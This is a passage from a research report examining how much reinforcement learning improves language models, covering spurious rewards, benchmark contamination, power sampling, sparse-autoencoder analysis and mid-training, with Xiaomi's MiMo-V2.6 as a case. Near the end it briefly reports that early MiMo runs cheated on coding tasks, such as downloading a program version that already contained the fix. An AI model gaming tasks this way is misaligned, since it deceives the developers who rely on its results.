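Yang's split describes what changed but can't show that the rewards caused it. Replacing the rewards with useless ones is one way to test this. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained for mathematics, with five kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

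| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding attempts at random produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. By the test proposed at the start, that share of the improvement doesn't count as learning from the model's own attempts, because random rewards carry no information about which attempts were good.

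The effect depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, improved clearly when training rewarded wrong answers. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with useless rewards, and the OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct ones. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards raised the score clearly more than the other rewards, which changed it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

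Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a habit from pretraining. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28% without. RL with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half the observed gain. Other useful changes in the model's answers, such as less repetition, may explain some of the rest.

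The model can change this habit without any training. When Shao and colleagues made it begin each answer by saying it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model lacked the skill to solve problems with Python. Qwen2.5-7B was right 39.9% of the time when it used code and 61.5% when it didn't, and switching from code to plain language accounted for 94% of its average gain from RL.

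The advantages from coin-toss rewards average out to zero, so the change in the model probably comes from *clipping*, a common safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can move the model. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that since the model wrote the attempt, further rewards for the token no longer count, but penalties do. A token that started at 50% can reach this limit and get pushed back down, but one that started at 85% can't reach it, because 1.2 × 85% is more than 100%. Once a token's probability has fallen by more than 20%, further penalties no longer count, but rewards do. On balance, random rewards make common tokens more common, so the model does more of what it already usually did.

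When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. In the February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports a rival explanation in which the bias from clipping is too small for models to learn anything from, and strong models benefit whatever their family. The review describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are.

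The prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training with strings of random tokens in place of questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. The instruction can apparently elicit useful behavior even without a real question or an informative reward, and some of the random updates then strengthen that behavior.

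### Test questions in the pretraining data

A model can also do well on a benchmark because it has seen the questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue from there.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500: rest of the question reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
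| MATH-500: correct answer given | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: rest of the question reproduced exactly | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench: correct answer given | 2.0% | 1.0% |

No one can work out the answer to a question that is cut off in the middle, so the Qwen model must have seen many of these questions in pretraining. Its ability to answer cut-off questions disappears on the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5.

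Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, 700 at a time, so that the questions couldn't have leaked into its pretraining data. Rewards ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how close the answer was. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until its typical attempt was better than the best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no dependable gain, and rewarding the worse answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but its typical attempt never beat the best of its 16 attempts before training.

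Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards succeed because of leaked questions, not mathematical strength. This fits with clipping, which favors very probable tokens like those in a memorized answer. But besides being new to the model, long arithmetic may leave less room than MATH-500 for a change of approach, such as switching to code, so the experiment can't fully separate memory from other habits. *Exploration vs Exploitation* objects that its own training problems aren't among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math. But leaked test questions inflate a benchmark score whether or not the problems used for RL also leaked.

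Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain on MATH-500 only reversed a drop caused by the official chat template, which marks the user's question and the model's answer. Before RL, the Qwen model scored considerably lower with the template than without it. After RL, its score with the template was about the same as its earlier score without it.

The leak casts doubt on many studies that measured progress with Qwen2.5 on MATH-500. But correct rewards also improved results on the new arithmetic problems, on AIME 2025 and in model families that random rewards didn't help, so RL with correct rewards does produce real gains.

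### Better sampling from the untrained model

If RL mostly makes a model favor answers that were already likely, a better sampling method might have the same effect without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample answers using the simple form of sharpening described earlier, raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α, usually 4.

A lower temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose a model can start with A, which leads to one answer with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, sharpening only the first token gives A a weight of 0.4² and B a weight of 0.6², so A is chosen only 31% of the time. Sharpening complete answers gives A a weight of 0.4² and B a weight of 3 × 0.2², so A is chosen 57% of the time. Karan and Du's method, *power sampling*, sharpens complete answers,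 so it favors a beginning that leads to one very likely answer over one that leads to several less likely answers.

Calculating the probability of every possible answer is impossible, so the software approximates:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything from there.
3. It always accepts the new version if the sharpened probabilities favor it, and otherwise accepts it only some of the time.
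4. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next block.

This takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a method that is designed to sample with the same probabilities and reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

The table compares the models before and after GRPO training on mathematics problems. All scores are pass@1 percentages. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems first used to evaluate Codex.

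| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

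On MATH-500, power sampling gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 87% of the gain from GRPO, and lowering the temperature alone gave it 67% of that gain. The results for Phi, which had already been through SFT, are less informative because GRPO hardly improved it at mathematics and made it worse at programming, so the GRPO-trained version was easy to beat.

Results differ for newer models and harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on two Qwen3 models and a Llama 3.2 model, all trained with RL straight from pretraining. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's results is that Zhang and colleagues measured gains from baseline scores at a fairly low temperature. But if one measures Karan and Du's results from their low-temperature scores too, power sampling still recovers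 61% and 70% of the gain for the two Qwen2.5 models.

On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it raised the share of attempts without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. More attempts also got stuck in repetition, which power sampling can favor because a long loop can be very probable without being correct.

What did RL add, then? Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B before and after RL side by side on 120 AIME problems. The untrained model wrote the answer, except where the two models' favorite next tokens differed. There, the software inserted the RL model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions, or some 250 tokens in a typical answer, and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL:

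| Method | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 10.0% |
| Untrained model, always starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Untrained model with the RL model's token where they disagree | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The RL model's usual opening word accounts for 35% of the gain in benchmark score, so some of the gain can be shallow. Most of it comes from later choices, which are hard to imitate. For example, the RL model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the pretrained model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its score to 4.5%.

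Power sampling uses only the model's own probabilities, so any part of the score gain it recovers didn't require a verifier. The model may have learned the rest from the rewards. On hard problems, the rest seems to come from a few decisions with large consequences, which can't be identified from the pretrained model's probabilities. This evidence comes from small models and one training recipe.

### What changes inside the model

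*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looks for the effect of RL inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that learns to rebuild such a list from a few *features*, patterns that often have a recognizable meaning, such as the start of a new paragraph. Separately trained autoencoders learn different features, which makes models hard to compare. The paper's method, Fixed-SAE Track, therefore trains one autoencoder per layer on data from the base model and all the RL checkpoints, so that each feature means the same thing in all of these models.

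The main experiment followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through SFT, over 13 checkpoints of GRPO on mathematics. Most of the change occurred in about ten features. The change was also concentrated near the output, and the largest shift in layer 27 was almost five times as big as the largest in layer 6. RL strengthened features for arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, new steps and the markers around formulas, and weakened features for the things and units in the problem.

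These features suggest that the model was mainly learning how to lay out an answer, and the scores agree. *Strict* accuracy requires the right answer inside the requested tags, while *lenient* accuracy ignores the tags. The short RL run raised strict accuracy a great deal and lenient accuracy much less. The study then added the strengthened features directly to the base model's internal numbers, without changing its weights:

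| | Base model | Base model with added features | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Answers with the requested tags | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

In this test the added features did at least as well as RL, and by the study's overall estimate they recover about 80% of the gain. Adding random features did not have the same effect. A developer who looked only at strict accuracy would have seen the score more than triple, mostly because a program could now find the answers.

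After another 2,000 training steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the model used the right tags 98% of the time. Formatting therefore improved first, with about 86% of the strengthening complete within 50 steps, and reasoning improved slowly afterward. Short experiments are likely to overstate how much of RL's benefit comes from formatting.

The study is limited because its model is small and started with a severe formatting problem, which larger models rarely have. The autoencoder was also trained on the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its features could therefore miss changes that matter only in the middle of a long solution, such as changes in how the model detects mistakes.

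### Reliability and long attempts as capabilities

The base model already had the necessary knowledge, but that doesn't make finishing and reliability lesser gains, because small differences in reliability compound on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 78% of the time.

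With 500 steps, the chances of success are 0.004% and 8%. In eight attempts, the less reliable model would almost certainly fail every time, while the other would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Yang's method would count this as reach, even though the only change was that each step became more reliable. The numbers are only illustrative, since real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but they show why small reach on short physics problems doesn't rule out large reach on the long software tasks in Xiaomi's run.

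Making good use of a long attempt is also a skill. After RL, the Qwen3-4B model of Zhang and colleagues wrote about 6,500 tokens per AIME problem, twice as many as before. Longer answers and writing "Wait" don't explain its success on their own. One experiment forced the model without RL to write "Wait" whenever the word was among its five most likely next tokens. All 282 answers with six or more forced "Wait"s were wrong, even though the RL model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer.

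Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, extends this argument. Suppose a developer trains a model on attempts of up to 100,000 tokens. If the model does no better with a million tokens than with 100,000, training has set the limit on how much computation helps. If it does better with a million, it shows what Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*, a gain from using more computation per task than it used in training.

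Tillman defines the training limit N so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each, which keeps a few unusually long tasks from distorting the measure. Two numbers describe the extrapolation beyond N. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* is the share of the expected further gain that appears. If a model scores 50% at N and its earlier curve predicts 60% at ten times N, but it reaches only 55%, the slope is 0.5.

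Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had little or no such ability, and that developers began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to come more easily in fields where a model can recognize partial progress, such as mathematics or cybersecurity. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers rarely publish how much compute they spent on each training task.

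If Tillman is right, any test at a fixed budget can miss part of what RL achieved. Yang's results hint weakly at this, since 18 of the 20 models were still more reliable than the base model at the next budget above the training limit. But base models also improve with more tokens, as they did at 64,000. To show that RL gave a model the ability to use very long attempts, one would have to test it before and after RL at budgets well above the training limit and find that the gap persists or widens.

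## What mid-training adds before RL begins

The result of an RL run depends on the model it starts from. Xiaomi justifies its mid-training stage by saying that it gives the model a larger exploration space, but *MiMo-V2.6* does not define or measure that space. Other researchers have measured something close to it, and some have compared RL with and without mid-training, a comparison Xiaomi left out.

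### Measuring the exploration space

If each rollout succeeds at a task with probability p, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16.

| Success rate per rollout | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Average number of rollouts until the first success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 27.6% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 10 |

If mid-training raises the success rate on a hard task from 0.001 to 0.02, a benchmark score barely changes, but 17 times as many groups of attempts now contain a success that RL can reinforce. This saves a lot of money when attempts are long. Xiaomi spent at most about $1.50 per attempt with its larger model. At that price, the first success costs about $1,500 on average at a success rate of 0.001 and $75 at 0.02.

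The share of groups of 16 samples with at least one success, averaged over tasks, is the base model's pass@16. Pass@k is therefore a practical measure of the exploration space when k is close to the group size that RL will use. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) also uses pass@k as a proxy for coverage. Pass@k counts only complete successes, so a model that gets halfway to a solution in many different ways still scores zero.

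The average success rate is a much worse guide. Suppose two base models both have a pass@1 of 10% on the training tasks. One always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, so the attempts in each group either all succeed or all fail, and RL has nothing to learn from. The other solves each task 10% of the time, and 81% of its groups contain both successes and failures.

### What poor coverage costs

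Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the cost of rare successes? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a mostly negative answer. They define the *coverage coefficient* C as the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of

π*(y | x) / π(y | x).

Here π is the base model, and π* is the best model that training could reach with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. If π* gives a correct proof a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.001, C is at least 900. C is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one. Huang and colleagues use a similar coefficient, but theirs concerns the model's most likely response, whereas here an outside reward determines which responses are good.

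Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of responses an algorithm has to sample grows at least in proportion to C. Their proof uses a single prompt with one good response, which the base model almost never writes. An algorithm can try different settings of the model's parameters until one of them makes the good response likely, but the number of samples this takes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Otherwise it has to draw about C responses from the base model. (It could also score a sizable share of all possible responses, but there are far too many possible texts for that.)

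Foster and colleagues present an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that keeps the number of reward checks modest even when coverage is poor. It has the base model write many responses and requests rewards mostly for those that differ enough from the ones it has already scored. The amount of generated text still grows with C. The algorithm helps a lot if each check takes an expert's time. It would have helped Xiaomi less, because Xiaomi spent far more on generating rollouts than on grading them.

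Feedback during an attempt can also reduce how much the model has to generate. Suppose a solution takes ten decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time, so only one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds on average. If something could check each decision as the model makes it, each would take about two tries, or about 20 in total. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind under an additional assumption about the form of the best model.

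The theory covers simplified models in which training adjusts only the last layer, and its worst case may be far from typical. It also leaves out how practice on easier tasks can help with harder ones, which may improve poor coverage during a run.

An exploration bonus can also widen the search during RL. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gave a bonus to attempts whose internal representations in the model differed from those of the other attempts in the group. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the bonus needed 80 attempts to match what the same model trained with plain GRPO achieved with 256. With many attempts, it also kept up with the base model, while the plain GRPO model fell behind.

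Tuyls and colleagues also tried using the same measure of variety, without any training, to choose which finished answers to check. This reduced the number of answers they had to check but not the number they had to generate, in line with the theory. They suggest bonuses for variety as a remedy when the starting model almost never produces a rewarded answer. Mid-training is another remedy, which changes the model before RL begins.

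### Llama and Qwen under the same RL

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) investigated why RL works much better on Qwen models than on Llama models. They gave two base models that had not been fine-tuned for chat, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, the same GRPO training on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its scores rose substantially on both easy and hard benchmarks. Llama tended to state a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit. Its scores rose only slightly, and on school mathematics they fell.

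The researchers then mid-trained the Llama model on 20 billion tokens, varying the training data between runs, and repeated the RL. The quality of the mathematical web pages strongly affected the results. Base models mid-trained on two collections, MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus, had fairly similar scores before RL. RL then brought large gains to the model trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro but only marginal gains to the one trained on FineMath-4plus, which still fell into repetition.

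Replacing a tenth of the web text with long worked solutions considerably improved the results after RL but made RL unstable. Answers suddenly became much longer and scores dropped. Raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, largely fixed the instability.

In a longer mid-training run, Wang and colleagues saved the model after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens and applied RL to each version. The 70- and 100-billion-token versions scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token version scored higher afterwards.

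The final recipe starts with 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. It then adds 20 billion in one of three variants, which contain short worked solutions, long ones or a mix. The table shows the average score on four mathematics benchmarks before RL, and how the models compared afterwards.

| Model with 3 billion parameters | Average before RL | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama | 10.6% | Well behind Qwen2.5 |
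| Short solutions | 25.5% | Slightly behind Qwen2.5 |
| Mix of short and long | 27.3% | Slightly behind Qwen2.5 |
| Long solutions | 23.5% | Level with Qwen2.5 |

The variant with long solutions started lowest of the three and finished highest, so a base model's score is an unreliable guide to how much it will gain from RL. One possible reason is that this variant's successes were spread over more tasks, as in the example of the two models that both score 10%. Wang and colleagues don't report pass@k for their base models, so this is a guess. Another possible reason is that the mid-trained models stopped repeating themselves. Matching Qwen on MATH-500 is also a slightly odd target, since Qwen2.5 models probably saw many of its questions in pretraining.

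The small Llama model learned from its own attempts during RL, but it could do so mainly because of text that other models had written or improved. Mid-training used 220 billion tokens, while 400 steps of RL at these settings produce at most about 7 billion. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had cleaned up and rewritten much of the web text in the mid-training data. In the variant with long solutions, 30% of the last 20 billion tokens were worked solutions distilled from stronger reasoning models.

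### How much prior exposure RL needs

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data Llama and Qwen were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on data they had generated themselves. Each model has 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. They measured a problem's difficulty by its number of operations, and the pretraining problems in the main experiment had 2 to 10 operations. An attempt counts as correct only if every intermediate step is right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

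On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found. On harder problems, the result depended on which problems were used for RL. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The reward stagnated when RL used problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the model almost never solved, or 7 to 10 operations, which it could already solve.

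Zhang and colleagues then asked how much a model must already know about a subject for RL to work. The same arithmetic can appear in different stories, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They gave the model a common kind of story at all levels of difficulty, from 2 to 20 operations, and a rare kind with only two operations. RL then used both kinds equally, with up to 20 operations.

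When the rare stories made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to teach the model to solve harder problems of that kind. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and the gain in pass@128 reached 60 points. Before RL, the model had never seen a hard problem in a rare story, but it had learned the vocabulary from the rare stories and the arithmetic elsewhere, and RL apparently taught it to combine them.

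The share of rare stories needed depends on what they contain, so the 1% figure doesn't hold in general. Even 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million, and the real threshold lies somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the rare stories covered the full range of difficulty, and the ability then carried over to them even when RL used only common stories. When the 1% contained only the simplest rare stories, RL on common stories alone barely helped. Performance on the rare ones improved sharply only when they made up about 10% of the RL tasks.

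A third experiment tested mid-training itself. Zhang and colleagues started from the model pretrained on 2 to 10 operations and divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had used. The best division depended on the goal:

- On problems with 11 to 14 operations, models did best with mid-training alone or with a fifth of the budget for RL.
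- On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it paid to spend most of the budget on RL after a modest amount of mid-training.

This is good evidence that mid-training and RL have different effects. But mid-training also gave the model correct worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, while RL alone provided only feedback on whether the model's own attempts were right. The 10.8 points therefore reflect extra outside information as well as better preparation. The result also may not carry over to coding agents, because it comes from a 100-million-parameter model trained only on arithmetic stories.

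### Mid-training on the model's own solutions

In these experiments, a computer program or stronger models wrote the worked solutions. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been through SFT, and the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

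The mathematician George Pólya described general approaches to solving problems, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into parts. For each question and each approach, the procedure was:

1. Describe the approach to the model, show it four worked examples, and sample 128 solutions.
2. Throw away the solutions with a wrong final answer.
3. Have a separate reward model pick the remaining solution that best follows the approach.

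Mid-training then consisted of SFT on up to 64 different solutions per question, and ordinary GRPO followed. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks. As a comparison, STaR, a 2022 method that repeatedly trains a model on its own correct answers, was run for one round.

| Mid-training | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.08% | 46.30% | 44.21% |
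| STaR | 13.02% | 46.32% | 45.69% |
| 16 approaches per question | 11.29% | 47.67% | 48.09% |
| 64 approaches per question | 11.50% | 48.17% | 47.62% |

After RL, the model with 16 approaches led the model without mid-training by 3.9 points on pass@64, up from 1.4 points before RL. The lead grew mostly because RL lowered pass@64 by 2.1 points without mid-training, while raising it slightly with 16 approaches. So mid-training helped mainly by preserving the model's coverage during RL. Pass@1 would again have been a misleading guide, because STaR had the highest pass@1 before RL.

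RRV and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 1 − ε, one RL update changes that probability by an amount proportional to ε². If the model instead divides its probability evenly among N tokens, the change in the chosen token's probability is proportional to (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). The factor is 0.0001 for ε = 0.01 and about 0.19 for N = 4. A reward therefore barely changes a model that is almost certain how to continue, but has a much larger effect on one with four plausible continuations. When an attempt fails, most of the probability it loses goes to the other plausible continuations, so the model tries another approach.

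Two further experiments support the idea that variety matters. With the number of examples fixed at 7,408, mid-training on 16 approaches to each of 463 questions gave a relative improvement of about 7% over mid-training on one solution to each of 7,408 questions. But mid-training on varied solutions with wrong answers left the model worse after RL than no mid-training.

RL also seemed to make the model combine approaches more often. According to a language model judge, 7 of 30 solutions used more than one approach before RL, and 17 of 30 did afterwards. Some benefits carried over to other kinds of problem. On a test of assigning people to teams based on a story, accuracy after RL was 39% with mid-training on 32 approaches and 23% without it.

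RRV and colleagues describe their setup as self-improvement without distillation from stronger models, but people supplied the questions, answers, descriptions of the approaches and worked examples, and another group had trained the reward model. In this report's terms, the model is learning from its own attempts before RL starts.

### Reinforcement learning as mid-training

RL can also serve as the mid-training stage. Xiang and colleagues tried this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already followed instructions. They picked math problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. A model learns almost nothing from such problems through ordinary RL, but people had written solutions to them.

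Only a copy of the base model has access to these solutions, not the model under training. The copy grades each attempt from 1 to 5 by how much of the written solution the attempt contains, and the software converts the grades to rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose four attempts are all wrong and get grades of 2, 1, 4 and 1. A test of the final answer would give all four a reward of 0, so every advantage would be zero. With the grades, the rewards are 0.25, 0, 0.75 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the third attempt gets an advantage of +0.50.

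A second version grades the attempt after every section and rewards each later section for the change in the grade. If the grade rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0.25, the update reinforces the section that raised it and discourages the one that lowered it. This resembles the case in which a search takes far less work when feedback comes after each decision instead of at the end.

After 230 steps of this training, the model went through 500 steps of ordinary RL, which rewarded only correct answers. Xiang and colleagues report that their method prepared the model for this stage better than SFT on the written solutions, ordinary RL on the same problems or a form of self-distillation. Pass@k rose as well as pass@1. SFT may have done worse because human solutions are very different from what the model would write, so imitating them can disrupt the way it already reasons.

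The base model assigns the rewards, but it uses solutions that people wrote. Grading with a solution is much easier than grading without one, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have supplied the rewards without those solutions.

*Thinking Mid-training*, a 2026 project at Meta, applies the idea to ordinary text. An annotator model first inserts thoughts into passages of pretraining text, for example the reasoning that links two lines of a derivation. Llama-3-8B learns to write such thoughts through SFT. During RL, it then reads the beginning of a passage, writes some thoughts and predicts how the passage continues. A judge model compares the prediction with the real continuation and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Because the real continuation serves as the answer, the method can train on ordinary text, which is far more plentiful than mathematics problems with answers.

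After a later stage of ordinary RL on mathematics problems, the average score on five reasoning benchmarks was 38.4% with the full mid-training and 12.0% without it. SFT on the annotated text accounted for most of the difference. With 7.8 billion tokens of this SFT and no RL in mid-training, the final score was 33.5%. Increasing the SFT to 10.5 billion tokens raised it to 34.8%. Adding RL to the original 7.8 billion tokens instead, for a total of 8.7 billion, raised it to 37.9%. Additional tokens therefore raised the score more when used for RL than for SFT, though RL uses more compute per token.

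### Xiaomi's mid-training

Xiaomi's mid-training data includes trajectories, which are records of agents doing coding, general office work, visual tasks and research. It also includes text, code, images, video and audio. Most of the compute went into training on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, before the final extension to a million.

Xiaomi also made several technical changes during mid-training. It replaced the optimizer, the algorithm that uses the model's errors to update its weights, with one that works better for the large batches of the later RL run. It also trained the model to work with very low-precision numbers, so that running it takes less computation. Because of these changes, even comparing the model before and after mid-training would not isolate the effect of the trajectories. That would require two mid-training runs with the same technical changes, one with the trajectories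 and one without.

The scores suggest that much of the improvement came before RL. The finished version of the previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scores 19.0% on DeepSWE, while the new Pro model scored 58.4% when RL began. RL then added 14.2 points, about a quarter of the total rise of 53.6 points. The other 39.4 points came from some combination of new pretraining, mid-training and SFT, but Xiaomi gives no scores that would separate them.

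In its description of mid-training, Xiaomi doesn't say which models or people produced the trajectories, or how many trajectories there were. They could have come from earlier MiMo models or from stronger models built by other companies. Anthropic's accusation that Xiaomi trained on Claude's outputs makes the source of these trajectories more important to know, but doesn't establish what it was.

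Xiaomi clearly states that one small part of the data came from early experiments in which MiMo sometimes cheated on coding tasks, for instance by downloading a newer version of a program that already contained the fix. Xiaomi turned these cases into training examples in which MiMo reflects on its mistake, rewrites the step and continues properly, so the model's own attempts and corrections helped prepare it for the next run. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this improved the model's alignment but gives no figures.

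### Chosen data or part of the loop?

If mid-training supplies the skills that RL later reinforces, whoever chose the mid-training data deserves part of the credit for the RL gain. Facebook Research reports scores with and without each stage, which allows a rough calculation of that share.

| | Before final RL | After final RL | Gain from RL in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without mid-training | about 2% | 12.0% | about 10 |
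| With thinking mid-training | 19.0% | 38.4% | 19.4 |

RL on the same kind of problems added about twice as many points after mid-training as without it. Roughly half of the 19.4 points therefore depended on both stages, and crediting them to either one would be arbitrary. The starting score of 2% also looks too low to reflect the model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues measured 55% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, one of the five benchmarks, after showing it eight worked examples. Some of the benefit of mid-training must have come from the model learning to present an answer at all.

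The same caution applies to the 14.2 points that RL added to Xiaomi's model. Xiaomi had prepared the model for RL, and without that preparation the gain might have been much smaller. But RL may have done more than bring out abilities the model had gained in mid-training. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the hardest problems needed a large share of RL, and no amount of mid-training they tested replaced it.

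Whether mid-training can count as part of self-improvement depends on who wrote the data:

| Mid-training | Who wrote what the model learned from | Other outside help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Web authors and stronger models | Choice of data |
| Zhang and colleagues | A computer program | Choice of difficulty |
| RRV and colleagues | The model itself | Questions, answers, approaches, worked examples, reward model |
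| Xiang and colleagues | The model itself | Problems and written solutions |
| Facebook Research | An annotator model, then the model itself | Original text, judge model |
| Xiaomi | Not stated, apart from MiMo's corrected mistakes | Choice of data |

When the model writes the solutions, there is little reason to distinguish mid-training from RL, because both train the model on its own attempts and use answers from outside it. Microsoft AI made the two even harder to separate when it used a million successful rollouts from earlier RL to prepare a new base model. If MiMo's trajectories came mostly from earlier MiMo models, Xiaomi's process would be closer to self-improvement than its RL run alone suggests. If they came from another company's model, the stage was distillation, and RL built on skills MiMo had learned from that model.

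Gains from a loop that includes mid-training could in principle compound, because a better model might write better data for its successor. None of these studies ran the cycle more than once. One result from RRV and colleagues suggests that a stronger model doesn't always write better data. They replaced the small model's own solutions with 16 per question from QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning model. These solutions were less varied, and pass@64 after RL was lower. However, only the small model had been given Pólya's approaches as instructions, so QwQ-32B might have written better data with the same instructions.

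## Who supplies the tasks, the tests and the grades

Besides mid-training data, a developer supplies an RL run with tasks, environments in which the model attempts them, verifiers and graders that score the attempts, and training code. Someone also has to choose which tasks to use. The more of this the model provides, the closer the run comes to the middle meaning of self-improvement, in which the model supplies its own training signal.

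People usually supply many of the tasks, tests and grades. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that AI companies recruit people with doctorates to write difficult questions and *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for graders to apply. Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor have large businesses finding these experts. Even a small set of tasks takes a lot of work to prepare. The developers of Qwen3 used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of RL, but the questions had to be new to the model, hard but within its abilities, and spread over many subfields.

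### The ledger for MiMo-V2.6

The table shows who supplied what for Xiaomi's run. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code repository.

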